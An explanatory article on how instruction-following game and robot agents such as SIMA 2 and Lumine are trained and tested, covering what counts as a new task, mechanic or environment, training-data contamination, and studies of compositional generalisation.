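# How instruction-following agents generalise to new tasks and mechanics in unseen 3D environments

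## What is an instruction-following embodied agent, and how is it trained and tested?

An embodied agent perceives a world from a position inside it and changes that world by acting. Examples include a household robot and a program that plays a 3D video game from the picture on the screen. An instruction-following agent must also carry out requests in ordinary language, such as "chop down the tree" or "open the map", using controls such as a keyboard and mouse, a gamepad or a robot's joints. Much of the research takes place in games and simulated rooms, which are varied and where mistakes do little harm. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues noted in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) that if an agent crashes a spaceship, researchers can just restart the game.

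Each game has its own mechanics, the rules that determine what an action does. In The Gunk, an adventure game about cleaning up an alien planet, the player holds the left mouse button to suck up a black and red substance with a handheld device. In many other games, the same button grabs an object. Newcomers often learn the difference from an on-screen cue, which is text, an icon or a highlight that shows which actions are possible or which button performs them. The Gunk shows the words ABSORB and HOLD. People who have played a few games quickly pick up a new game's rules. It is much less obvious how far agents can do the same in a world they weren't trained in.

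### One step of the loop

One example is Lumine, an agent that researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance trained in the open-world game Genshin Impact (*Lumine*, 2025). Every 200 milliseconds, the agent receives the current screen as a 1280 by 720 pixel image. Its context also holds the instruction and up to 20 recent steps, or about four seconds of play. The agent uses these to write one short line of text. The line starts with three numbers, which set the mouse's sideways movement, its up or down movement, and the turn of the scroll wheel. Six groups of keys follow, and each group applies for 33 milliseconds.

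Suppose the task is to open a treasure chest slightly to the right. The sample line in the paper starts with 92, 0 and 0, which turns the view 92 units to the right. The first three groups of keys contain Shift and W, which make the character dash forward. The next two contain W and F, the key that opens chests. The last contains only F, so the character stops moving. A program turns the line into real key presses, the game advances, and a new frame arrives. The agent writes its next line from what this frame shows, whether the chest is open or still out of reach.

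A key stays down if it also appears in the next group, and otherwise it comes up. This matters because tapping a key and holding it can do different things in a game. To hold a button for two seconds, Lumine has to list it for ten steps in a row.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 works in much the same way. It takes in video frames and an instruction, and outputs short runs of mouse movements, clicks and key presses from a set of 96 keys (SIMA Team, 2025). It can also write text that is not an action, such as a plan or a reply to the user. Neither agent gets the game's hidden data, such as the coordinates of the chest. An agent whose actions are commands like "craft axe" needs a new set of commands for every game. *Game-TARS* (2025), another ByteDance paper, instead reduces the controls to three operations (move the mouse, click a button, press keys), which exist in any computer game.

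Commercial games do not pause while the agent computes, so an action can arrive after the scene has changed. To account for this delay, Abi Raad and colleagues trained SIMA, the predecessor of SIMA 2, to predict the action for a moment slightly later than the image it receives.

The agent's policy is the learned function that maps the images and words received so far to a probability distribution over the next action. With the chest two metres ahead, a good policy might put most of its probability on W and a little on F, then a moment later put most of it on F and a little on W.

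### How the agent learns

The usual first step is behavioural cloning. People play while software records their screens and key presses, and the policy trains to predict the actions that they took. If a player holds W while walking towards a campfire, training raises the probability of W for that view and that instruction. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), from a DeepMind group, writes the quantity that training drives down as

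$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\ln \pi_\theta(a_{n,t}\mid o_{n,\le t})$$

Here $B$ is the number of recordings in a batch, $o_{n,\le t}$ is everything the player in recording $n$ had seen and read up to time $t$, $a_{n,t}$ is what the player then did, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The sum grows by about 0.1 if the policy gave the key the player pressed a probability of 90%, and by about 2.3 if it gave that key 10%.

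The recordings need instructions attached. To get them, the DeepMind group paired people in the Playroom, a simulated room full of toys and furniture. One person, the setter, improvised a request, and the other, the solver, carried it out. This produced 610,608 episodes with 320,144 different setter utterances. *SIMA 2* uses such pairs and also single players who describe their own play afterwards. The second method captures more natural behaviour, but the descriptions did not cause the actions. ByteDance reduced the need for labels by training Lumine first on 1,731 hours of play with almost no instructions, then on 200 hours with them.

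Cloning has two weaknesses. The first is that more than 90% of actions in long recordings repeat the previous one, according to *Game-TARS*, so a policy can score well by repeating its last action and still miss the moments when the player switches to a new one. *Game-TARS* therefore gives repeats less weight: a new action counts fully, its first repetition half, the next a quarter, and so on.

The second weakness is that errors compound. A policy that drifts off a bridge into a river is more likely to err again, because recordings of competent players contain few views from the river. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* cites a theoretical bound under which the loss from such errors can grow with the square of the episode's length, whereas the loss from isolated mistakes would grow only linearly. In an unfamiliar game, the agent starts in a situation that the recordings don't cover.

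In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from rewards instead of from recordings of a player. It receives a reward when it succeeds, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In one episode from *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017), the agent is told to pick the pink striped ladder and earns a positive reward for doing so. Picking a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair or a blue striped hairbrush earns a negative reward, so no single word of the instruction is enough to choose correctly. In the paper's simplest set-up, with one room, two objects and a one-word instruction, the right object scored 1, the wrong one scored −1, and the episode ended after 300 steps if the agent had picked neither.

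Learning by trial and error is slow at first, because an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts to produce a success it can learn from. Commercial games make this harder, since each copy of the game occupies a graphics processor and most games provide no score for tasks such as "gather wood". SIMA 2 therefore starts with cloning, to get an agent that succeeds fairly often, and then uses reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program can verify.

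Many recent agents start from a vision-language model, which is pretrained on large amounts of text and images, takes both as input and produces text. Given a screenshot from a survival game, such a model can probably name the campfire in the distance. But it may not be able to walk there, because its pretraining did not involve pressing keys and seeing the view change. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a vision-language model trained further to produce actions. SIMA 2 is a VLA that began as Google's Gemini model.

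The term comes from robotics. *RT-2* (2023) showed how to write a robot's movements as text tokens, the small units in which a language model reads and writes. In OpenVLA, a later robot model, seven tokens set the gripper, three directions of movement and three of rotation. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) explains that tokens that used to stand for pieces of English must come to stand for movements. This may be easier for game agents. *Lumine* argues that a language model already has some grasp of what key presses and mouse movements are for, so the agent can keep its ordinary vocabulary and write down the keys.

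In 1972, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU obeyed typed requests in a small simulated world, with every rule of language and of that world written by hand. Hermann and colleagues instead had their agent learn words from reward in simulated rooms. DeepMind then turned to imitation, first in the Playroom and a year later in the multi-room Playhouse. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) introduced the Playhouse and an agent called MIA. The SIMA project applied the same approach to commercial games in 2024. In 2025, Game-TARS, Lumine and SIMA 2 were each built around a large pretrained model.

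The interesting test is whether the agent can act in a world that its training left out, and this test became harder with each step. In a zero-shot test, the agent has had no training or practice in the test environment. Abi Raad and colleagues, for example, train an agent on recordings from all their environments but one and then give it instructions in the missing one, such as Goat Simulator 3, where the player is a goat that can lick and headbutt things. "Zero-shot" here refers to training in how to act. A pretrained model's training data may still have included text about the game or pictures of it.

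### How a test works

A test task consists of a saved starting state, an instruction, a time limit and a success check. For "craft a stone axe", the researchers might load a game in which the character already carries wood and stone, give the instruction, and check whether the character makes an axe before time runs out. The SIMA researchers take their starting states from the save files of expert players. Scripts boot the game, click through its main menu and load the right file.

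The Playhouse allows a more exact method. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) replay a recorded human episode up to a chosen moment, forcing the agent to repeat the human's actions, and then give the agent control. Every agent therefore faces the same situation, and can face it ten times if necessary. The method requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, which is hard to arrange in a commercial game.

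A player, human or machine, can fail a test without misunderstanding the task, because the tests have time limits. The first SIMA agent focused on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to complete, and some limits in the SIMA 2 tests are as short as three seconds. Experienced human players often ran out of time under those limits because they weren't paying attention at the start, the connection lagged or the controls were fiddly.

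The remaining part, the success check, causes most of the problems. Researchers determine whether the agent succeeded by reading the environment's internal state, detecting text on the screen, or asking people to judge a video.

A program can check whether an agent succeeded by reading the environment's internal state, provided that researchers built the environment themselves or that it exposes its data. For "lift the cube", the program compares positions. These checks are quick and repeatable, and they can be strict. In the first SIMA tests, touching a distractor object counted as immediate failure in many tasks, even if the agent then did the right thing. But somebody has to decide in advance how high a lifted object must be, and whether a sofa needs to rise as far as a cup. Many reasonable instructions correspond to no state that a program records, such as "make a pile of rocks to mark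 this spot", an example from Abi Raad and colleagues. Scripted checks also cover only the tasks that someone thought to script. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compared rankings of agents by scripted tasks with rankings by people who had interacted with them, and found only moderate agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would be perfect agreement).

Most commercial games don't expose their internal state, but they display a lot of text on screen. Optical character recognition software, which turns pictures of text into text, can look for the message that appears when a player mines carbon in No Man's Sky or collects wood in Valheim. This check is easy to run and needs no human judgement, but it misses events that produce no on-screen text, and some games display very little. It can also count a lucky success, since an agent that flips through menus may briefly bring up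 the right words. The newer SIMA tests therefore require the text to stay visible for several seconds where the task allows it, and a subset of tasks also limits how many actions the agent may take after finishing. These stricter rules lower the original SIMA agent's scores, so success rates from the 2024 and 2025 papers are not directly comparable.

Relying on text detection may also complicate tests of how agents handle unfamiliar mechanics. It is best suited to games that display the most text, and some of that text may explain what the agent should do. Results from such games may not carry over to games that provide less explanation.

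Human raters can judge almost any instruction, but they are slow and expensive. In the first SIMA study, the judges had at least 16 hours of experience in the game, and typically five rated each video. The researchers told them to fail an agent that did something irrelevant before completing the task. Several ratings are necessary because people disagree. In the Playroom, one setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard, which was also next to the table. The researchers counted this as a success, though the setter presumably meant the aeroplane.

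Raters also make plain mistakes. Those in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reached close to 90% balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on true successes and on true failures. The researchers reviewed 100 episodes by human players that annotators had marked as failures. In 59, the player had failed, most often by not attempting the task. Of the other 41, 11 were successes marked wrongly, 15 were judged too strictly (an annotator might reject a row of objects because a potted plant in it lay on its side), and 15 were ambiguous, often because people disagreed about what counts as pink.

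## What counts as a new task, a new mechanic or a new environment?

Even with a perfect success check, a score from an unseen world is hard to interpret without knowing what was new there. An agent that learned to chop trees in one game might be tested in another where trees look different, or in one where they look the same but can only be cut down with a stone axe. Both new games are unseen, but they test different abilities.

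### A family of worlds

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to describe such differences. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats the training and test worlds as members of one family. A context, such as a random seed or a list of settings, identifies each world and stays fixed throughout an attempt. In Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels, the context is the level's seed. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 seeds and then score it on levels drawn from all possible seeds.

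In slightly simplified notation, the world with context $c$ is

$$\mathcal{M}_c = (S, A, O, p_c, \phi_c, R_c, T_c)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, $A$ the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations. The starting state is drawn from the distribution $p_c$. The function $\phi_c$ turns a state into what the agent observes, and $R_c$ gives the reward. $T_c(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Everything with the subscript $c$ can differ from one world to the next, but Kirk and colleagues assume that the set of actions is the same everywhere.

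Researchers then choose a set of training contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$, and a set of test contexts, $C_{\text{test}}$. In a zero-shot problem, the aim is to get the highest average reward in the test contexts. The test is still zero-shot if the agent uses what it has seen so far in the current attempt, for example by pressing a button, seeing that nothing happens and trying another.

The generalisation gap is the difference between performance under training conditions and performance under new ones. With $J(\pi, C)$ as the average reward of policy $\pi$ over the contexts in $C$,

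$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $J$ is the success rate. An agent that completes 80% of tasks in its training games and 50% in a new game has a gap of 30 percentage points.

An agent can have a small gap without generalising well. A policy that presses random keys fails about equally often everywhere, so its gap is close to zero. The gap also shrinks if the test world is easier than the training world. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents mainly by their test scores, with the gap as a supplement.

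Commercial games make this problem worse, because there is no obvious way to match the difficulty of tasks in a Viking survival game with that of tasks in a goat simulator. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore compared agents within one game, so that the tasks stayed the same and only the training differed. They trained a specialist on recordings of that game alone and expressed the other agents' scores as a percentage of the specialist's. A weak specialist raises these percentages, however, making the other agents look better than they would against a strong one.

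### Five changes to one task

Suppose a character holding an axe stands in a meadow, two metres from an oak. The instruction is "chop down the tree". Each left click swings the axe, and the oak falls after five swings. Here are five ways to make this task new.

| What changes | The new version | Part of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The oak is now a snowy pine in a cartoon style | $\phi_c$ |
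| Layout or starting state | The tree is behind a hut and the axe is in a chest | $p_c$ |
| Instruction | "Pick the mushrooms next to the tree" | The words the agent reads, and $R_c$ |
| Control interface | The E key swings the axe, and a left click opens the map | $T_c$, through the key bindings |
| Mechanics | A swing only cuts if the player holds the button until a ring fills | $T_c$, through the game's rules |

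A new instruction doesn't always set a new goal. *SIMA 2* describes a user who sent the agent an axe emoji and a tree emoji, from which it inferred that it should chop down a tree. The reward is the same as if the user had asked for this in words. A request for mushrooms, by contrast, changes which outcome counts as success, and the agent can learn this only from the instruction because it can't see the reward function.

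Controls and mechanics are harder to separate. A keyboard has the same keys in every game, so the set of actions really is fixed, and both kinds of change end up in $T_c$. It helps to split the transition into two steps:

$$T_c(s' \mid s, a) = G_c\big(s' \mid s,\; b_c(a)\big)$$

The key binding $b_c$ turns a left click into a swing, and the rule $G_c$ determines what a swing does to a tree. Moving the swing to the E key changes only $b_c$, while requiring a ring to fill changes only $G_c$. Some games change both in a way that is hard to separate. In The Gunk, for instance, a player learns the binding and the rule for the suction device together.

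A change in mechanics may also leave the first frame looking exactly as it did before. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) sort changes by how they affect the policy. A change is visual if the initial images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would now have to act differently. In their base task, "put carrot on plate", a carrot that looks the same but weighs more is a purely behavioural change, so the policy cannot detect it from the initial image. Likewise, an agent facing the unchanged oak has to work out the new rule from an on-screen cue, trial and error, or something it learned earlier.

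The robot scheme and the table classify some changes differently. Moving the oak behind a hut alters only the starting state in Kirk and colleagues' terms, but Gao and colleagues would call it both visual and behavioural, because it changes what the agent sees and the route it must take. The robot scheme is better for predicting which changes will be difficult for a policy, while the table is better for identifying what the researchers changed in the world.

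Existing tests cover these changes unevenly. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments for testing generalisation. The starting state varies in 42 of them, the observations in 29, the reward in 20 and the dynamics (the transition rules) in 19. Only one varies the dynamics alone. They say this is because repainting or rearranging a simulator's objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable rules.

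The size of a change matters as well as its kind. In an example from the same survey, a policy trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Testing it with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way, while testing it with friction at 0.2 goes outside the familiar range. Many game mechanics, such as holding a button until a ring fills or clicking five times, don't lie on any such scale. Kirk and colleagues rank an unseen value of a setting whose values have no order as the hardest case, and they see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to handle it. The agent would need knowledge from elsewhere, such as related worlds, or a way to adapt during the test.

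### From a new save file to a new game

Researchers rarely change one setting at a time. They keep a state, a task or a whole environment out of training, then test the agent on it.

All of the SIMA 2 tests, even those in its training games, start from saved checkpoints that are not in the training data. In the training games, the agent therefore can't succeed by replaying memorised key presses, but the menus, maps and items are still familiar from training.

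A held-out task is one the agent hasn't trained on, set in a game it has. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Gamer that trained extensively on the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail. Its developers kept two side quests out of training. After pretraining on gameplay, the agent reached 34.4% of the milestones in one quest and 47.9% in the other. After reinforcement learning, it reached 80.0% and 83.6%. The gain is large, but Luo and colleagues point out that it doesn't show transfer to an unseen game.

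A held-out environment is a game or world that researchers keep out of action training entirely, so the agent encounters new visuals, menus and mechanics all at once.

A higher step on this ladder is not always harder, as Luo and colleagues warn in their own comparison of new maps, new modes and new games. A new mode of an old Atari game can change the rules, and policies have failed after such apparently small changes, while two games with different titles may share most of their controls and objectives. Abi Raad and colleagues got especially strong zero-shot results in WorldLab, one of DeepMind's research environments, but they note that it runs on the same engine as the research environments used in the agent's training, and that many of its tasks need only general skills such as recognising an object by its colour.

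A new game changes so many things at once that a single score can't show which obstacles the agent overcame. Two agents told to chop a tree in an unfamiliar game could get the same score for different reasons. The first might recognise the tree 90% of the time but find the right button only 50% of the time, and the second might do the reverse. If the two steps are independent, both agents succeed 45% of the time, but more visual training would help the second a lot and the first hardly at all.

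Abi Raad and colleagues found that in some games a zero-shot agent and a specialist had similar overall scores, but the specialist tended to do well on interactions peculiar to the game, while the zero-shot agent tended to do better on skills that many games share. Measuring how well an agent handles unfamiliar mechanics therefore requires the scores for the tasks that depend on them.

Luo and colleagues propose tests that change things separately before changing them together. Researchers would first alter the layout or appearance but keep the rules, then move the controls but keep the task, then alter the rules but keep the scene. The five changes above, each present or absent, give 32 versions of the tree task. Comparing the original with the five versions that contain only one change would show which change harms performance most. The other 26 versions matter because changes can interact.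 An agent may cope with an unfamiliar button or an unfamiliar tree, but fail when both are unfamiliar. These tests need a game whose rules researchers can edit, which excludes most commercial games.

### New to which part of the agent?

Whether a world is new depends on which training data you compare it with, and an agent built from pretrained parts has more than one set. The first SIMA agent contained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into numbers the policy can use. These encoders had already been trained on images from some of the games that Abi Raad and colleagues left out of the agent's action training. The researchers kept Goat Simulator 3 out of both kinds of training, so any success there couldn't come from encoders that had already learned from the game's graphics.

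It is much harder to ensure that a test world is new to an agent built on a large pretrained model, because the pretraining data may include the world itself or descriptions of it, such as a walkthrough, a list of key bindings or thousands of captioned screenshots. This is called contamination. Minecraft, for example, can be absent from an agent's action training but common in the underlying model's pretraining data. The SIMA 2 researchers therefore tested on both Minecraft and ASKA, a game that had only been on sale since June 2024. A recent release date makes contamination less likely but doesn't rule it out, because players write guides soon after a game appears and the next model may be trained on them.

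One way to estimate contamination is to quiz the model. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) used 100 short questions on each of the official Pokémon games Red and Crystal and two unofficial modifications, Brown and Prism, about which far less text exists. One question asked what the player must collect to light a fireplace near the start of Prism. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 200 questions about the official games correctly and 58 of the 200 about the modified ones. Some of those 58 may be good guesses based on other Pokémon games. A high score at playing Pokémon Red would be poor evidence that this model can master an unfamiliar game.

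Another approach is to change the words. Luo and colleagues describe SpireBench, a test that consistently renames every term in the card game Slay the Spire but keeps the rules the same. A fall in performance suggests that the model had relied on knowledge attached to the old names. But performance could also fall if a card's original name hints at what it does and its new name doesn't, because the model then loses a clue that any newcomer would have used.

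Researchers can also build games from scratch, but a model may still be able to describe their mechanics from screenshots. In Lin, Qian and colleagues' *OmniGameArena* (2026), a model recognised none of the twelve new games but could describe the mechanics of half of them this way.

A model can know about a game without being able to play it. A wiki page can supply the rule that oaks need a stone axe, and screenshots can make an oak easier to recognise, but neither gives practice in steering a character towards one. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test on point-and-click adventure games, quizzed two models about particular situations in the games. GPT-4o showed signs of contamination or made-up knowledge in three of ten questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed none, but it played better. In one case GPT-4o revealed knowledge specific to the game and then failed to carry out the matching action. Ten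 questions is a very small sample, but this case shows that contamination doesn't guarantee success.

Whether contamination is a flaw depends on the claim. Training on the wiki is fine for an agent meant to be a helpful companion in Minecraft, just as it's fine for people to read a guide before they play. But researchers who claim that an agent worked out an unfamiliar mechanic from the screen need evidence that it hadn't already learned the mechanic in training.

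### Novelty in the world and novelty to the agent

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran SAIL-ON, a programme on AI systems that must cope with unexpected changes. The programme focused on novelty that violates the assumptions in an agent's model of the world, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), so the same event can be novel to one agent and routine to another. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics puzzles from the same line of research, mentions Langley's alternative description of novelty as a transformation of elements in the environment.

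Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, also define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. They argue that if novelty depended on experience, two agents with different histories would never face the same novelty and could not be compared fairly. They separate changes to the dynamics from changes to the process that generates scenarios, which sets the starting states and the scoring. In their examples, which involve carts that balance poles, limiting how much pushing each agent can do changes the dynamics, while doubling the starting speed of some blocks changes only the scenarios.

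For agents built on web-trained models, neither definition is enough alone. A list of differences between Valheim and ASKA doesn't show whether the model was trained on text about ASKA. The agent's own assumptions are closer to what matters, but nobody can list everything a model has learned from the web. Careful testers would report both what changed in the world and what they know about the model's exposure to it.

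SAIL-ON researchers also sorted novelties into eight types: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. (One version of the list has "rules" instead of "environments".) In the forest, a tree that explodes when struck would be a new object, and a rival woodcutter would be a new agent. A storm that knocks trees over would be an event, and a spell of darkness would be a change of environment. "Actions" covers only what other agents do. A second oak doesn't count as a novelty, because it is another instance of a familiar type. A repainted oak wouldn't count either under Molineaux and colleagues' formal definition, which requires a new object to affect how the world behaves.

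These types distinguish several sorts of mechanic that the five-way table groups together, but they have no separate category for a remapped keyboard or a reworded instruction. In the world of the carts, a program receives symbols such as positions and speeds. A game agent, however, has to work everything out from pixels and act through keys, so changes in appearance and controls can make it fail before the new rule matters.

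The programme's methods also differ from zero-shot testing in measuring how well an agent recovers after a change. *NovelGym* (2024), an open-world testbed, first trains an agent in an unchanged world and then introduces the novelty. Researchers measure the immediate drop in performance, let the agent interact with the changed world, and measure again. A zero-shot test measures only the performance before this practice, so it could rank an agent that starts fairly well and never improves above one that starts badly and recovers within minutes.

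The 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues shows that the term "general game playing" covers many different arrangements. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system, uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks but trains separate policies for them, so only the learning method carries over. General game-playing programs reuse a solver and receive the rules of each new game in a formal language. SIMA 2 reuses one set of trained weights in every game. Other systems get demonstrations, rules or time to explore before they are scored in the new game. Direct evidence of zero-shot transfer comes only from an agent that uses its trained weights in a new game without training on that game or seeing demonstrations of it.

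### Questions to ask about a claim

When researchers report that an agent generalises to an unseen environment, these questions help to establish what they have found:

- Did the rules change, or only the scenery, the starting point or the wording?
- How many of the test tasks depend on the new rules? An agent can follow "go down the hill" in a strange game with skills from almost any other.
- What had each part of the agent trained on? This includes the base model, any image encoders and the reinforcement learning stage. For SIMA 2, the last of these left out both ASKA and the Minecraft tests.
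- What help did the agent get during the test? Rules, demonstrations, a list of controls, extra attempts and notes from earlier attempts all make the task easier.
- What is the comparison? The people who set the human baseline for SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft had never played those games, but they received written instructions on the core mechanics and controls. They were new to the game without having to discover all of its rules.
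- How many new worlds were there? A thousand attempts in one game give a precise estimate for that game. They give very little idea of how much the score would vary in the next one.

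## What in the training makes an agent combine known words and actions in new ways?

An instruction that combines familiar words in a way the agent has never seen is a much smaller novelty than a whole new game. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", even on hearing it for the first time. Handling new combinations of known parts is called compositional generalisation. Researchers have mostly studied it in small simulated worlds with agents trained from scratch, because this lets them control exactly which combinations the agent meets in training.

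### Lifting a pencil for the first time

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in a simulated room seen in first person. Each trial put two everyday objects in random places and gave an instruction such as "find a toothbrush" or "lift a helicopter". To find an object, the agent had to come within two metres and keep looking at it for five time steps without lifting it. To lift one, it had to hold the object more than half a metre up for two seconds. Choosing the wrong object ended the trial without a reward. The agent practised finding every object but lifting only some of them.

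Suppose an agent has often found the pencil but never lifted it. It is now instructed to "lift a pencil", and next to the pencil is a toy helicopter it has lifted many times.

To succeed, the agent needs to recognise a pencil from its name whatever the verb is. Training didn't require this, because "pencil" only appeared with "find", so the agent could have learned the whole phrase as a single signal. It also needs to have learned "lift" as one routine (approach, grip, raise, hold) that it can apply to any object, and not as a separate routine for each object it has lifted. Finally, it has to follow the new instruction even though every past trial with the word "pencil" rewarded looking and not lifting. A policy that learned to stand and look at the pencil whenever it read "pencil" would score perfectly in training and fail here, and so would one that reads "lift" and grabs the helicopter.

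Hill and colleagues' agent lifted the held-out objects with near-perfect accuracy. It was also near-perfect at lifting objects by name after it had practised lifting all of them only by colour ("lift a green object"). In a harder version, the agent practised lifting all the objects but putting only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the others in the right place more than 90% of the time, which meant carrying each one over, avoiding the headboard and letting go gently.

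The researchers point out that handling the objects was physically easy. In this room, the agent lifted a pencil and a helicopter in the same way, despite their different shapes. A white box appeared around any object within reach, and a vertical line showed where a held object would land. The result is therefore good evidence that the agent combined the right verb with the right noun, but weak evidence that it could handle an object in a new way.

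### Building the analogy in

Ordinary training had worked much less well two years earlier. *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) used a 3D world based on Minecraft with seven types of object, such as pigs and sheep, and three actions: visit, pick up and transform. The agent trained on only some of the pairs of action and object. It succeeded 99.8% of the time on those pairs and 34.8% of the time on the rest.

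The researchers then added a training objective that builds in analogies. The network represents each task as a vector $\varphi$, and the objective pushes these vectors towards

$$\varphi(\text{visit, pig}) - \varphi(\text{visit, sheep}) \approx \varphi(\text{pick up, pig}) - \varphi(\text{pick up, sheep})$$

Swapping a pig for a sheep should change the task's vector in the same way whatever the verb is. Giving every task the same vector would also satisfy this, so other terms in the training objective prevent it. If the relation holds, the vectors for three of the four tasks made from two verbs and two objects determine the fourth. Success on unseen pairs rose to 99.5%.

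Training with analogies requires somebody to know which tasks are analogous. In another test, "interact with" meant picking up some types of object and transforming others, and the agent had practised it on only some of the types. Its success rate on the remaining types was 2.2% without the analogies and 99.7% with them. Nothing in the agent's practice showed which group a new type belonged to. The researchers supplied that knowledge through the analogies, so the 99.7% is weak evidence of what an agent can work out alone.

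Oh and colleagues also tested longer lists of instructions. A controller read the list and passed one subtask at a time to the skills the agent already had. After training on lists of four instructions, the agent completed 75% of lists of twenty, or 56% when the lists included unseen instructions. One mistake fails the whole list, so if mistakes are independent, these rates correspond to about 98.6% and 97.1% per instruction. An agent without the separate controller completed only 1% of the training lists. It struggled with instructions such as "pick up 3 pig", where it had to keep count.

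Hill and colleagues used no analogy objective. Their world, objects and learning algorithm all differed from those of Oh and colleagues, so we can't tell from these two studies why one agent needed that objective and the other didn't. But Hill and colleagues found one likely factor, the number of different things an agent practises on.

Researchers tested whether agents could apply negation, as in "find something that is not a box", to new words. With two objects in the room, guessing would be right half the time. An agent trained on negation with six words scored 40% on words it had never seen negated, which is worse than guessing. With 40 words it scored 60%, and with 100 words 78%. Accuracy on the training words fell from 100% with six words to 91% with 100. The researchers suspect that the agent with six words had learned "not a box" as a list of the other training objects, which doesn't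 help with a word that has never come with "not". A hundred lists are harder to memorise, so the general rule presumably becomes easier to learn than the lists.

### Why variety helps

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer in training for the wrong reason. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) found one in SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model for robots. The researchers divided the workspace into five regions and trained the model with each object in only three of them. It picked the requested object 44% of the time in those three regions and 0% of the time in the other two, although it had seen every object and every region in training. The model had learned to associate objects with places, so in the other two regions it no longer even reached reliably towards the right object.

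Larger robot models have similar trouble. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) tested models that succeeded on 82% to 98% of the tasks they were trained on. On four kinds of changed task, most of which recombined familiar parts, their average success rates ranged from 3% to 39%. Pretraining on web data evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can recombine what it has learned.

Variety helps because a shortcut that works in one world tends to fail in another. Suppose "the bed is on the left" is true in half of all rooms. If an agent trains in one room, the rule has a 50% chance of working there. If the agent trains in ten rooms, the chance that the rule works in all of them is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Looking for the bed works in every room, so training favours it more as the number of rooms grows.

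The extra rooms have to differ in the right respect, though. If the software that generates them always puts the bed on the left, the agent can still use the shortcut after training on a million rooms. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found a similar pattern in vision models: more training examples of the same combinations were not enough for models to recognise new ones, while a wider range of concepts helped even when the dataset stayed the same size.

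Some of the variety in training comes from the agent's own point of view, which changes as it moves. Hill and colleagues built their putting task both in the 3D room and as a flat grid seen from above. Each version had ten objects, and the agent practised putting only three of them. On the other seven, agents scored 63% in the room and 40% in the grid. When the grid's view moved with the agent, the score rose to 60%, so most of the difference came from the point of view rather than the third dimension. Each figure averages only five agents. The 63% is also well below the 90% from the earlier putting test, which had more objects, and this again suggests that the number of objects matters.

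Moving around seems to help too. In a colour-and-shape task, a network that judged single still images chose correctly on 80% of new combinations, whereas an agent that could walk up to the objects scored 100%. An agent approaching a red ball sees dozens of slightly different views for one instruction. Language may matter less than one would expect, since agents that had to discover the target object by trial and error, without any instruction, also did much better than chance on new combinations of colour and shape.

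### Hundreds of thousands of games

DeepMind then expanded the range of tasks enormously. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, introduced XLand, which generates 3D landscapes of ramps and platforms and fills them with coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Its goals are formulas, not sentences. One might be

$$\big(\text{hold}(\text{me, purple sphere}) \wedge \text{near}(\text{me, yellow sphere})\big) \vee \text{see}(\text{me, opponent})$$

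The agent receives the formula in coded form and earns a reward at every step when the formula is true. A formula has up to three alternatives of three relations each, drawn from about 200 basic relations, which allows more than $10^{18}$ goals. The final agent trained on about 700,000 games, a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

The researchers kept the test games and worlds out of training. The agent got some reward in 95% of the test tasks. The rest turned out to be impossible even for people, and some of these required the agent to make an opponent hold an object. This is a weak measure, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. A stricter measure compared the agent with the best mixture of agents available for each game, and the agent reached at least 82% of that reference in nine games out of ten.

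Before hide and seek, the agent had never played against an opponent whose goal was to stay unseen. Some of its training games had required it to see its opponent, but the opponent always had a different goal. It still followed hiders closely, and when hiding it moved away from the seeker and put a ramp between them.

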